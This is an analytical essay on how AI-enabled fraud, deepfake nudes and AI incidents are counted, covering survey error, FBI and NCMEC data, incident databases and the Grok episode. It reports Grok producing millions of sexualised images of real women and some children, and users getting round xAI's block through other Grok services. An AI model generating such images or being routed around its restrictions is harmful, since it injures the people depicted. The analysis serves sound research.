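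Fraud victims can't tell whether a chatbot or a person wrote the messages that deceived them, so a survey that asks whether the scammer used AI mostly measures suspicion. Suspicion would rise after a month of news stories about voice cloning, even if scammers' methods stayed the same.

False answers have the opposite effect. Florêncio and Herley note that if 1% of people have had an experience and 1% habitually lie, up to half of the positive answers could be invented. Scam classifiers have the same problem with false alarms. The low rates in some of UNICEF Innocenti's countries limit how common false answers could be there. Only about four children in the Montenegrin sample said yes, so the rate of false answers was at most around 0.4%, or 1% allowing for chance. Unless children in North Macedonia are much more inclined to invent such experiences, most of the 4.3% who said yes there were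 reporting something real, or at least something they sincerely believed.

### One respondent and ten billion dollars

A false yes can do only limited damage to a percentage. In a sample of 1,000 it adds 0.1 percentage points. A false amount of money has no such limit. Florêncio and Herley consider a survey of 1,000 people that researchers scale up to 200 million adults. Each respondent stands for 200,000 people, so one who reports losing $50,000 adds:

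$50,000 × 200,000 = $10 billion

Nobody can report a negative loss, so no equally large error in the other direction can cancel this one.

The same thing happens when everyone tells the truth. Suppose 10,000 of the 200 million adults each lost $50,000, for a true total of $500 million. A random sample of 1,000 has about a 5% chance of including one of them. If it does, the estimate is $10 billion, 20 times too high. Otherwise the estimate is zero. The average over many surveys would be correct, but any single survey would be badly wrong.

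Real losses are less extreme than this but still very unequal. Florêncio and Herley calculate that if 2% of 1,000 respondents are victims and their losses are as concentrated as American wealth, about half of the estimate will come from one person.

In a 2006 survey of identity theft by the US Federal Trade Commission, which reached almost 5,000 people, the researchers discarded two answers, one of them a claim of $999,999 for stolen intellectual property. Including both would have added $37.3 billion to the estimated losses of $15.6 billion. The commission's estimates for 2004 and 2008 were $47 billion and $54 billion. With the two answers included, the 2006 estimate would have been about $53 billion, in line with the other years, but excluding them made losses appear to fall sharply and then recover.

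A larger sample reduces the effect of each exaggerated claim but not the average upward error. Schneier, in *Cybercrime as a Tragedy of the Commons*, quotes a version of the argument with 5,000 respondents, in which a false claim of $25,000 adds $1 billion to the estimate. Each dollar claimed is multiplied by 40,000, compared with 200,000 in a sample of 1,000. But the larger sample will also contain about five times as many people who exaggerate, which on average offsets the smaller multiplier.

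Florêncio and Herley suggest comparing the mean loss with the median, the loss of the victim in the middle. For American wealth the mean is about four times the median, and they consider simple random sampling inadequate when the gap is that large. They recommend ignoring any survey that gives no median. Because wealth is concentrated, the US Survey of Consumer Finances draws an additional sample of very rich households. A fraud survey could similarly add a sample of customers with large disputed transfers if banks helped to draw it.

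Their conclusion that cybercrime surveys deserve "no faith whatever" is fair for dollar totals but too harsh for surveys that only count victims, provided the experience is common enough that true reports clearly outnumber false ones.

### Asking people whether they made the images

Thorn also asked respondents whether they had used technology to make deepfake nudes of someone else. Of the 1,200 young people, 24 (2%) said yes and another 1% preferred not to answer. If the respondents were a random sample, the 95% interval would be 1.2% to 2.8%, but many offenders presumably lied. By comparison, 7% said they personally knew someone who had made such images of a minor.

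Offender surveys can supply details that victims and payment records don't. Of the 24 makers Thorn surveyed, 71% had found their tools through social media and 53% through search engines. A similar survey could ask how much people had paid and how many individuals they had depicted. Those answers would replace the invented figure of 20 images per person used earlier to estimate the number of victims from a nudify service's revenue. But 24 people are too few for a reliable average. If 23 of them had made ten images each and one had made 5,000, the mean would be 218 images.

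A list experiment makes it easier for people to admit something shameful. Researchers randomly split a sample into two groups. One group sees four harmless statements, such as "I have edited a photo on my phone", and reports how many are true without saying which. The other group sees the same four plus "I have used AI to make a nude picture of someone I know". If the first group averages 1.80 and the second 1.84, the extra 0.04 means that about 4% of people have done it.

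In another method, randomised response, each respondent flips a coin that only they can see. Those who get heads say yes whatever the truth, and those who get tails answer honestly. If 51% say yes, about 50 points come from heads and the remaining point comes from the half who answered honestly, so the estimated true rate is 2%.

Both methods add a great deal of noise. The table assumes that 2% of people have made such images, everyone follows the instructions, and the number of true statements has a standard deviation of 1.

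| Method | 95% margin with 1,200 people | Sample needed for a margin of ±1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | ±0.8 points | about 750 |
| Coin toss | ±5.7 points | about 38,000 |
| List experiment | ±11 points | about 154,000 |

Researchers can reduce the noise in a list experiment by choosing harmless statements that rarely apply to the same person, but a survey of 1,200 people would still be too small to give a reliable estimate. Suppose the true rate is 4% and only half of offenders admit it. A direct question gives about 2%, which is two points too low. The list experiment is right on average, but its estimate would be off by more than two points about three times out of four. List experiments make more sense for common behaviour that people often conceal, for instance if 30% had done something and only 10% admitted it.

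List experiments have other weaknesses. Someone for whom all five statements are true reveals the secret by answering "five", so researchers have to choose harmless statements that are rarely all true of the same person. Careless respondents may also give higher numbers when the list is longer. Because researchers never learn which respondents are offenders, they can't ask them which tool they used or what they paid.

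### Business surveys by companies that sell protection

Security vendors publish surveys in which managers report deepfake fraud against their companies. These are weaker evidence than the surveys of young people, even when the managers answer honestly, because a vendor can sell more protection if the threat looks large, and it chooses the questions and which results to publish. Florêncio and Herley quote a warning by Anderson and colleagues that security vendors and police forces have a vested interest in over- or under-reporting.

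They also collected public claims about cybercrime made within two years of each other. A Cisco fellow put losses at $560 million, and AT&T's chief security officer told the US Senate that revenues were about $1 trillion, almost 1,800 times as much. Part of the gap may exist because one figure measures losses and the other revenues, but no plausible ratio between the two would explain all of it.

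Business surveys are often ambiguous in the same way. A manager who says the company has "experienced" deepfake fraud could mean a suspicious phone call that an employee ignored or a transfer of millions of dollars. A survey that counts both together measures attempts rather than harm. The manager may also be unable to tell whether a caller used a cloned voice or was a good mimic.

Another error comes from treating a sample of managers as a sample of companies. Suppose there are 100 large companies with 50 managers each and 5,000 small ones with one manager each, and criminals have tried deepfake fraud on 80% of the large companies and 5% of the small ones. In a random sample of managers, half would come from large companies, and 42.5% would report an attempt. But only 330 of the 5,100 companies, or 6.5%, would have faced one. A headline that "more than 40% of companies" had experienced deepfake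 fraud would give more than six times the true share.

One large loss can distort a survey's average, as Florêncio and Herley explain. If the multinational that lost $26 million in Hong Kong appeared in a sample of 1,000 companies, it would raise the average loss by $26,000. Extrapolating to a million companies would then add $26 billion to the estimated total because of one case. Before using a vendor's survey, an analyst should look for the exact question, how the vendor found its respondents, how many companies lost money, and the median loss. If the vendor publishes none of these, the analyst should treat the result more as advertising than as an estimate.

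### Where surveys do better than payment records

Surveys are better than payment records for counting people depicted in sexual images, because they include victims of free tools and of software that offenders run on their own computers. They can also test estimates based on payments. The revenue of 18 nudify websites implied that between 260,000 and 9.2 million people were depicted in six months. UNICEF Innocenti's survey estimate of 1.1 million a year covers only children aged 12 to 17 in nine countries. The low end of the revenue-based range, equivalent to 520,000 a year, is therefore far too small to be a worldwide total for all ages and tools.

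Payment records don't show victims' distress. UNICEF Innocenti found that children who had suffered any kind of online sexual abuse were four times as likely as their peers to have suicidal thoughts and behaviours. Some of this association may exist because offenders seek out children who are already unhappy. Interviewing the same children repeatedly would help to show whether the abuse or the distress came first.

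Payment records are better than surveys for measuring large financial losses, which are too rare for most surveys to capture and too easy for respondents to misremember. A bank has the exact amount of a $26 million transfer, whereas a survey would probably miss the company that lost it. Records are also better for tracking changes from month to month. Suppose the share of children with AI-made images of them rose from 2% to 3% in a year. Two independent random samples of 1,000 would detect that rise less than a third of the time. Offenders might also have moved to different tools by the time researchers published the second survey.

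## Counting complaints, mandatory reports and recorded incidents

Complaints to the authorities capture many of the large losses that surveys miss. In 2025, 18,589 people told the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center that they had each lost more than $100,000 in cases involving cryptocurrency, according to its *2025 IC3 Annual Report*. Technology companies must also report some crimes to a national hotline, and several groups collect press accounts of AI incidents. All these counts miss the people who never report anything. They also depend on someone labeling a case as involving AI, and the most misleading published figures come from misreading that label.

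### What "AI related" means in an FBI complaint

The centre received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion. It labelled 22,364 of them (2.2%) "AI related", and these had losses of $893 million (4.3%). The label means only that the complaint mentions AI. It can therefore include people who suspect they saw a face swap on a video call, or who put their savings into a fake "AI trading robot", even if the scammers used no AI. It leaves out victims of romance scams who never realised that a chatbot had written the love letters.

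The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. The figures for individual crimes show why this isn't good evidence that AI doubles what a scammer takes:

| Crime type | AI-related complaints | Share of all complaints of that type | Average loss, AI-related | Average loss, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | 6.0% | $145,000 | $119,000 |
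| Business email compromise | 135 | 0.5% | $224,000 | $123,000 |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 626 | 2.7% | $30,000 | $40,000 |
| Fake technical support | 574 | 1.2% | $34,000 | $45,000 |
| Harassment and stalking | 763 | 3.5% | $1,900 | $1,300 |
| All complaints | 22,364 | 2.2% | $40,000 | $21,000 |

Investment fraud is the costliest of the large categories. It makes up 19% of AI-related complaints but only 7% of all complaints, which raises the average loss in AI-related complaints. For romance fraud and fake technical support, reported losses are smaller in complaints that mention AI than in the rest.

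Investment fraud accounts for $632 million of the $893 million in losses from complaints that mention AI. Losses from all investment fraud came to $8.6 billion, and the FBI takes the difference as a sign that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. That is probably true, but the two figures don't show it, because the amount of fraud that used AI is unknown. If scammers used AI in half of the fraud, or $4.3 billion, the victims who noticed and mentioned it suffered about 15% of those losses. If scammers used AI in only a tenth, or $865 million, the share is 73%. Both calculations assume that everyone who mentioned AI was right.

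One victim can greatly change the total losses in a smaller category. The 135 business email compromise complaints that mention AI total $30 million in losses, only slightly more than the Hong Kong multinational lost by itself.

The centre first used the label in 2025, so there is no trend to report yet. A rise in 2026 could mean that scammers are using AI more or only that victims suspect it more often.

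### Rows that don't add up to the total

The rows in the table of AI-related complaints by crime type add up to 13,496 complaints and $799 million, which is 8,868 complaints and $95 million short of the total. The FBI states that each complaint has only one crime type, so the rows should match the total. The table for all complaints has a similar gap, with 768,452 complaints in the rows and 1,008,597 in the total.

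The report does not explain the gap. Complaints that fit no listed type should appear in the table's row for "other", and unclassified complaints should not have the AI label, because the report's definitions state that the label becomes available only after a crime type has been selected.

The gap affects complaint counts much more than losses. The rows contain 60% of the AI-related complaints but 89% of the losses, because the listed complaints average about $59,200 and the missing ones about $10,700. Shares also depend on which total is used. Investment fraud is 32% of the AI-related complaints in the rows but 19% of all AI-related complaints.

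### From $893 million to $6.3 billion

The Consumer Federation of America, an association of consumer groups, has tried to adjust the FBI's figures to account for victims who don't complain. It estimates that Americans lost $148.2 billion to online crime in 2025 and puts AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion (beSpacific, *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes*, 2026).

The method seems to be a single multiplication. The total is 7.1 times what the FBI recorded, the federation's cryptocurrency estimate of $80.7 billion is 7.1 times the FBI's $11.4 billion, and:

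$893 million × 7.1 = $6.3 billion

A factor of 7.1 is correct only if victims report 14% of the money they lose. Police forces have estimated similar reporting rates, but their estimates are for the share of victims who report, not the share of losses. People who lose $200,000 are presumably more likely to complain than people who lose $50. If so, the reported share of the money is higher than the reported share of victims, and 7.1 is too large.

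For AI, the factor also multiplies a number that does not measure AI-enabled fraud. That number includes complaints about fake trading robots, and the calculation counts each of them seven times. The calculation also does not correct for victims who complained but did not notice the AI, so the result could be too high or too low. beSpacific also writes that AI-enabled fraud "added another $6.3 billion", which could lead readers to add that amount to the $148.2 billion. This would count the AI-related complaints twice, because they are already part of the FBI's total.

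### A million reports about training data

American companies that learn of suspected child sexual abuse material on their services must report it to the CyberTipline. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit, runs this hotline and passes the reports to the police. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* puts the number of reports linked to generative AI at 4,700 in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025.

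For half a year, many people mistook the 2025 jump for a surge in AI-generated abuse images. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* traces the misunderstanding to July 2025, when the New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, under a headline about AI-generated images of child sexual abuse flooding the internet. Amazon had sent 380,000 of those reports, and nobody outside Amazon and perhaps NCMEC knew what they contained.

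These reports came from Amazon's screening of its AI training data. Before training its models, the company checked images and videos from the public web against a database of known abuse material and reported the matches. The reporting form had a single checkbox labelled "Generative AI", which a company might tick for a new AI-generated image, a text prompt asking for one, or an old photograph in a training set. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that none of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated material. Bloomberg's investigation appears in The Star as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026).

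Most of the 1,098,047 training-data reports that Amazon filed in 2025 didn't concern abuse material either. Amazon's staff later confirmed 4,376 of them and retracted the other 1,093,671 as false positives. Amazon (2026) repeated these figures in a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, who had asked about the reports.

Here again, false alarms far outnumber real cases because real cases are rare, this time on a very large scale. Amazon scanned billions of files. If that means 2 billion, its tool wrongly flagged about 0.05% of them, a specificity of roughly 99.95%, yet only 1 flag in 251 was right. Amazon deliberately set a loose threshold to avoid missing anything. That is reasonable for cleaning a training set, but it makes the flags a bad basis for a crime statistic, particularly when nobody reviews the matches before sending them.

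Even the 4,376 confirmed files show only that Amazon's data collection picked up abuse material from the public web, which isn't evidence of AI misuse.

### What remains without Amazon

Taking out Amazon's reports leaves about 400,000 for 2025. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) attributes a figure of that size to Childlight, a child safety institute, and rightly warns that many of the reports do not establish what AI did. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) breaks the remainder down by type, and the size of the problem depends heavily on which types one includes:

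| Reports counted | Number in 2025 |
|---|---|
| All reports linked to generative AI | 1.5 million |
| Without Amazon's training-data reports | about 400,000 |
| Offenders possessing, making or trying to make AI abuse material | 182,000 |
| The same, without files altered or processed without a text prompt | 37,000 |
| Users making or possessing AI-generated abuse material | 7,000 |

NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* highlights the 182,000 in the middle row, which is the best of these figures for counting misuse. About 145,000 of those reports concern people who used an AI tool on an existing abuse file without typing a prompt. It's hard to know what they wanted the tool to do, though possessing such a file is a crime regardless. The 7,000 is closer to a count of finished AI-generated material, but it leaves out attempts.

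More than 133,000 other reports mention AI but don't include enough information to show how anyone used it. Some of them surely belong in the middle row, so 182,000 is probably too low a count of reported misuse. Another 12,000 reports concern training data at other companies. The published categories add up to 330,000, about 70,000 short of the remainder, and rounding may account for part of the gap.

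Pfefferkorn's January 2026 conclusion that there had never been a massive increase in AI-generated abuse material looks too strong given the breakdown that NCMEC published two months later. The 400,000 reports are a small part of the 21.3 million that the CyberTipline received in 2025, but they are six times the previous year's AI total. The conclusion was fair at the time, because the CyberTipline's head had just told Bloomberg that companies other than Amazon had sent AI-related reports in "really, really small volumes".

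Growth since 2024 may be even larger, because Amazon's screening probably inflated that year's figure too. Pfefferkorn notes that Amazon's AI account filed 30,759 reports in 2024. If the company ticked the box on all of them, they made up nearly half of the 67,000. Reports from the rest of the industry would then have risen elevenfold, from about 36,000 to 400,000. It is unknown how much of this rise came from offenders and how much from companies starting to look for such material or to tick the box.

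The checkbox also misses AI-generated material. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC staff classed more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, but the companies that reported them had marked just over 11,000 of these. Companies also used the label a million times for files that were not AI-generated. The staff's count is therefore the better measure of how much AI-generated material reaches the hotline, though it is a minimum, since the staff can't view every file and a good fake may look real.

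The total number of AI-related reports could well fall in 2026 even if offending doesn't, because Amazon has changed its screening to reduce false positives. That change may remove a million reports from the count. A comparison with the previous year would be more reliable if it excluded Amazon's reports from both years.

### How incident databases collect their cases

Complaint centres rely on people to report crimes, while incident databases draw mostly on published accounts, so the databases can include cases from any country and kinds of misuse that have no hotline. They are useful collections of examples, but their totals depend on how much publicity cases receive and how much work editors do, as well as on how much misuse occurs.

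The AI Incident Database, the oldest of the main incident collections, is a volunteer-supported project that covers everything from self-driving car crashes to deepfake scams. Its editors create a numbered record for each incident and attach the press reports about it, so a widely covered case counts only once. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) gives the total as over 750 incidents with more than 3,000 reports. By September 2026 the numbering had reached 1697, according to the database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*.

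The number of new records depends on where the editors look. Atherton (2026) counts 108 new incidents in the *AI Incident Roundup* for November 2025 to January 2026, 109 in the edition for February to April, and 148 in the one for May to July. The last increase doesn't mean that AI incidents rose 36% in three months, because the latest batch includes a concentrated set of reports from Kosovo, added after Atherton searched Balkan news and fact-checking services for cases the database had missed. Many of the events were old. A chart of incidents by country would show a surge in Kosovo because an editor had started searching its news.

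The AI Incident Database invites people to submit an event when in doubt, in the hope that shared criteria will emerge from the submissions. This makes sense for learning about new kinds of failure, but counts from 2021 and 2026 may be based on different definitions of an incident.

Counts for past years also keep growing. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* warns that the database updates earlier years and that reliance on the media probably makes the numbers too low. As with cryptocurrency scam totals, the most recent year is the least complete. Because the database records the gap between each event and its first press report, an analyst could partly correct for this by counting, in every year, only incidents that reached the press within 90 days. Older years would then no longer benefit from having had more time for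 reports to appear. Searches for missed cases would still add more incidents to some years than to others.

Press attention also affects which kinds of cases enter the database. In *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, Huwyler (2025) classified 133 of its incidents from May to November 2025 and put 81 of them (61%) under misuse. Only a few involved bias or models that had become less accurate over time, and Huwyler suspects that companies often keep such failures to themselves. A fake video of a politician, by contrast, can make the news the same day. The 61% therefore applies to AI failures that journalists wrote about, and misuse's share of all AI failures could be much lower.

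Most misuse never becomes news. The UNICEF surveys imply that people used AI to make sexual images of 1.1 million children in nine countries in one year. The database has fewer than 1,700 records across all years, countries and kinds of AI failure.

### Software that sorts the news

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify reports from the AI Incident Database, because human review becomes impractical as the number of reports grows, according to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Because the two sources contain the same incidents, adding their totals would count every case twice, and agreement between their trends does not confirm either one.

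The tracker adds a rating of harm. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* describes 13 categories, such as financial loss and psychological harm, each with five levels from negligible to catastrophic. One incident can appear in several categories, so adding up the category counts would count some incidents more than once. "Negligible" also includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so an expensive fraud could be rated negligible for financial loss if the press story omits the victim's losses. The developers report that the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. That is a reasonable standard for classifying incidents, but the tracker still omits incidents that nobody submitted.

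The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a more automated monitor. Software collects news articles from around the world, groups those that seem to describe the same event, and labels each event as an incident (AI led to harm) or a hazard (AI plausibly could lead to harm). The entries include the software's reasoning, which makes its mistakes easier to find. In one case, someone used an AI-generated image to try to get money from an elderly man but failed. By those definitions this looks like a hazard, but the monitor labelled it an incident on the grounds that AI had directly led to "attempted harm".

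That entry counts as one incident. So would the Hong Kong romance scam ring that took $46 million from its victims, if the software grouped all the coverage of it together. The software can also group reports wrongly. It may record three incidents when three newspapers describe the same deepfakes at a school in very different words, or merge cases at two schools in the same province into one. Translation probably makes both errors more common. The number of entries is therefore a poor measure of harm, even when each entry is accurate.

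*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a newer project, handles uncertain evidence better because it grades the evidence for each case. It lists 289 cyberattacks since 2023 in which someone stated or credibly suspected that the attacker used AI. In 146 cases the evidence is direct, such as an AI company's logs or malware that contacts a language model. In 110 cases a security firm or agency inferred the use of AI, for instance from the style of the code. In the remaining 33, the use of AI is only suspected.

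The site lists 5 attacks for 2023, 27 for 2024, 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to mid-November. According to the site, these counts reflect what people noticed and wrote up. Only 57 of the attacks were reported by two or more independent publishers, so the total depends heavily on single reports from AI companies and security firms, which publish only a fraction of what they see. In one year, Anthropic caught 560 accounts using Claude to prepare attacks. That is seven times the number of attacks listed for 2025, although one attacker may hold several accounts and many never reach a victim.

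These lists draw on partly different sources, so the overlap between them can help estimate how many cases are on none of them. That requires matching individual cases across the lists, which the published totals don't allow.

### The claim that AI drives 80% of ransomware

In ransomware attacks, criminals lock a victim's files and demand money to release them. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a 2025 working paper by researchers at the MIT Sloan School of Management and the security company Safe Security, examined about 2,800 such attacks and attributed 80% of them to AI. Security specialists ridiculed the paper that autumn. One of them, Kevin Beaumont, objected that it gave no evidence for its claim that almost every major ransomware group used AI, and that it included Emotet, malware that predates the current AI boom by years. MIT Sloan took the paper down.

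The evidence about the groups was part of the problem, but the paper's way of labelling attacks would have inflated the figure even with good evidence. The 80% was the share of attacks by groups that the researchers classed as AI users, not the share in which they found AI use. Suppose ten gangs carry out 100 attacks each, and investigators find that eight of the gangs each used a chatbot once, to translate a ransom note. Labelling by gang would count 800 of the 1,000 attacks as "AI-driven", even though investigators found AI use in only eight.

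At the other extreme, 16 of the 3,611 ransomware complaints in the FBI's 2025 data, or 0.4%, mentioned AI. That is no better as an estimate of how often attackers use AI, because victims see locked files and a demand for money and can't tell whether a model wrote the code. The paper gave an attack the label because of what its perpetrators might have done elsewhere, while the FBI gives it only if the complaint mentions AI. Neither number measures the share of attacks that involved AI, let alone the share that would have failed without it.

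### What new reporting laws will add

A new legal duty to report can change a count quickly. The REPORT Act of 2024 required American online platforms to report suspected child sex trafficking to the CyberTipline. Platforms sent 8,480 such reports in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025. NCMEC credits the law for the increase and considers the new figure a more realistic reflection of the problem. The twelvefold rise is therefore not evidence that trafficking grew. Counts from the first few years of any AI reporting scheme will need the same caution.

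The EU's AI Act imposes two such duties. Providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring, will have to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days. These incidents include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. This duty was to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have also had to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

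These reporting rules will cover little of the misuse discussed here. A face-swap program for scammers isn't a high-risk system under the Act, and its makers would be unlikely to report themselves even if it were. A developer of a general-purpose model might have to report a very large fraud that relied on the model, but only if it learned of the victims' losses, which it can rarely do from its logs.

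California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Developers of the largest models must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. From January 2027, the office must publish a yearly summary without names. The incidents include theft of a model that leads to death or injury, loss of control over a model with the same result, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The threshold for catastrophic risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. All the AI-related losses that Americans reported to the FBI in 2025 add up to less than $1 billion.

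## Estimating how much of the harm AI caused

Even when a victim is right that a scammer used AI, some or all of the loss might have happened anyway. An analyst therefore has to estimate the counterfactual, which is what the same offenders would have done without AI. A romance scammer could have paid someone who writes good English. Teenagers who make fake nudes of classmates could have learned Photoshop, though most would probably have given up.

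### The attributable fraction

Let R be how many times more harm an operation does because of AI. If a gang takes $150,000 with a chatbot and would have taken $100,000 without one, R is 1.5. The share of the harm that AI caused is the attributable fraction:

f = (R − 1) / R

For this gang, f is one third, or $50,000 of the $150,000. The formula is equivalent to the earlier u / (1 + u), because R = 1 + u.

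The result for the $893 million in AI-labelled losses reported to the FBI depends almost entirely on R:

| R | Attributable fraction | Attributable harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | $0 |
| 1.2 | 17% | $149 million |
| 2 | 50% | $447 million |
| 4.5 | 78% | $695 million |

The 4.5 is the revenue gap between cryptocurrency scams with and without visible payments to AI vendors. That gap could exist even if the AI tools had no effect on revenue. The other values are illustrative. Every row assumes that the scammers used AI, which is probably false for some of the complaints.

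Measuring R precisely matters most when R is small. Doubling R from 1 to 2 adds $447 million to the estimate, while doubling it from 4.5 to 9 adds only $99 million.

To find AI's share of all harm, including harm by offenders who don't use it, an analyst also needs p, the share of operations that use AI. If users and non-users would do equal harm without it, then:

f = p(R − 1) / (1 + p(R − 1))

With 30% of operations using AI and an R of 1.5, AI accounts for 13% of the total.

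Measuring R on existing gangs underestimates the harm AI caused, because it leaves out people who would not have offended without AI. All the harm those people do is attributable to AI. Competition between gangs causes an overestimate. Suppose two gangs are running romance scams on the same man, and a face swap helps one of them get his savings first. That gang's revenue rises because of AI, but he would have lost the money to the other gang anyway.

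### Sudden changes in access

A natural experiment is an event outside the researcher's control that gives some people access to a tool or takes it away. If nothing else changes at the same time, the change in harm shows the tool's effect.

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 makes a poor natural experiment for estimating how much harm AI caused. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) cites a study that found more crypto scam reports and more abusive internet addresses after the release than before. But the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed that same month, which may also have affected scam reports. People in most countries also got access to ChatGPT at once, which left few places to use as a comparison.

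Access to the image tools of xAI's chatbot Grok changed much more abruptly. In late December 2025, Elon Musk announced a feature that let users of the social network X edit any posted picture with one click. Many used it to undress women in pictures. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reports that xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers on 9 January. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports that on 14 January the company announced it had blocked edits showing real people in revealing clothing for all users, including subscribers.

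The New York Times reporters Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, used data from an analytics company to count the images Grok posted on X. Grok posted 311,762 in the nine days before 31 December and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, a fourteenfold rise. Fourteen is not a good estimate of R because the counts include images of every kind, and because Musk advertised the feature to a very large audience on 31 December by posting a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini.

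### How many of the images were sexual

Three groups examined samples of Grok's output. Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find women in 525,000 images and another to find sexual content, and they checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample for *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026). The earliest figures are in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) by AI Forensics, a European nonprofit that studies algorithms.

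| Source | Period | Images examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December–1 January | over 20,000 | 53% showed people in minimal attire |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December–8 January | 20,000 | 65% showed sexualised people |
| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 January | 525,000 | at least 41% showed sexualised women |

The results agree better than they seem to. Women made up 81% of the people in minimal attire in the AI Forensics sample, so about 43% of its images showed women dressed that way, close to the newspaper's 41%. The center's 65% also includes images of men and children. Scaled up to all the images Grok posted, the newspaper's figure gives 1.8 million sexualised images of women, and the center's gives about 3 million of women, men or children.

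With a random sample of 20,000 images, the sampling error in the estimate of 3 million sexualised images is only about 30,000 either way. Classifier errors could change the total much more. The Center for Countering Digital Hate reports an F1 score of 95%, which combines precision and recall. If both are 95%, the false alarms and misses cancel out. But 90.5% precision with perfect recall gives the same score, and the true total would then be 2.7 million. With perfect precision and 90.5% recall, it would be 3.3 million. For images of children, sampling error is the bigger problem. The center found 101 in its sample and estimated 23,000 in all, but sampling error alone gives a plausible range of 19,000 to 28,000.

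None of these figures is a count of misuse. The center did not analyse prompts or consent, so the 3 million would include any images that people requested of themselves in swimsuits. AI Forensics found that 95% of posts mentioning Grok were replies to other people's posts, which suggests that self-portraits were a small part. The number of people depicted is also unknown, because dozens of requests could use the same woman's photograph.

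### Why the fall in requests proves little

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted more than 428,000 posts between November 2025 and 1 April 2026 that asked Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance. Most came between the end of December and 11 January. There were just over 33,000 in February and just over 15,000 in March.

The number of requests can't be used to estimate the number of images. At the peak it was far too low, because Grok posted ten times as many pictures in nine days as the institute counted requests in five months. Part of that gap exists because many of the pictures had nothing to do with undressing women, and part because a keyword search misses unusual wording. By February the count was too high, because Grok appeared to have stopped complying, so most of that month's 33,000 requests probably failed.

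Press attention also changed around the time requests fell. News posts about AI-made sexual images in the institute's data rose from 3,307 in December to 18,510 in January. Coverage probably taught people that the feature existed and encouraged some to try it, while the outrage pushed xAI to restrict it. Companies tend to act when a scandal peaks, after which requests would probably fall even if the company did nothing. Suppose requests had peaked at 20,000 a day on 9 January and halved every week as people got bored. By 6 February they would have fallen to 1,250 a day, close to February's actual average of about 1,200.

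Samples of images avoid the problem of failed requests. AI Forensics' follow-up, *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), reports that the share of Grok's images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January. Boredom would presumably have reduced other kinds of pictures too, so the fall in share is strong evidence that something else contributed. Most of the drop seems to have come before xAI announced its block, so either the company had started blocking earlier or paying users asked for different pictures. An analyst who compared the weeks before and after 14 January would put much of the effect in the wrong period.

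The paywall allows a better test because for five days it affected only some users. Free users lost the feature on X on 9 January, and subscribers kept it until the 14th. Both groups read the same news, so an analyst with X's own data could use the change in output from accounts already subscribed on 8 January to estimate what free users would have done without the paywall. Suppose free users' output of sexualised images fell by 95% and existing subscribers' by 40%. Of every 100 images that free users had been making, 40 would have disappeared without the paywall, and the paywall prevented another 55.

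The analyst would have to still count free users who then bought a subscription as free users, or the paywall would look more effective than it was. It is unclear how many free users subscribed. AI Forensics found that verified accounts' share of image generations rose from 22% to virtually all, but that would have happened even if no free user had subscribed.

### Displacement to other tools

Closing a tool prevents less harm if offenders move to another one, which criminologists call displacement. On the day of the paywall, non-subscribers could still make pictures in the separate Grok app. After the second restriction, AI Forensics analysed 2,000 user conversations from 19 January and found that the overwhelming majority depicted nudity or sexual activity, according to Euronews' *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (2026). Users could avoid the block on X by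 using Grok's website or its image and video generator, Grok Imagine. The conversations are evidence that the abuse continued, but they don't establish whether it grew, so we don't know how much of the image-making stopped on X moved to these other services.

Some users may have gone to nudify sites instead. The 181 sites in the institute's survey averaged about 40 million visitors a month from December to March, so they could easily have handled these extra users. But that average would not show a jump in mid-January. Checking weekly traffic to the same sites would be a simple way to test for one.

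Prices might offer another way to estimate AI's contribution. Hughes and colleagues suggest that what sellers charge for fake nudes could indicate how well the safeguards on mainstream models work. A seller on one forum in 2023 asked $1 for one picture or $75 for 90. Prices should drop if a free mainstream tool starts producing such images, and recover if that tool closes. Sellers' costs have also been falling, so the price comparison would have to cover a few weeks rather than years.

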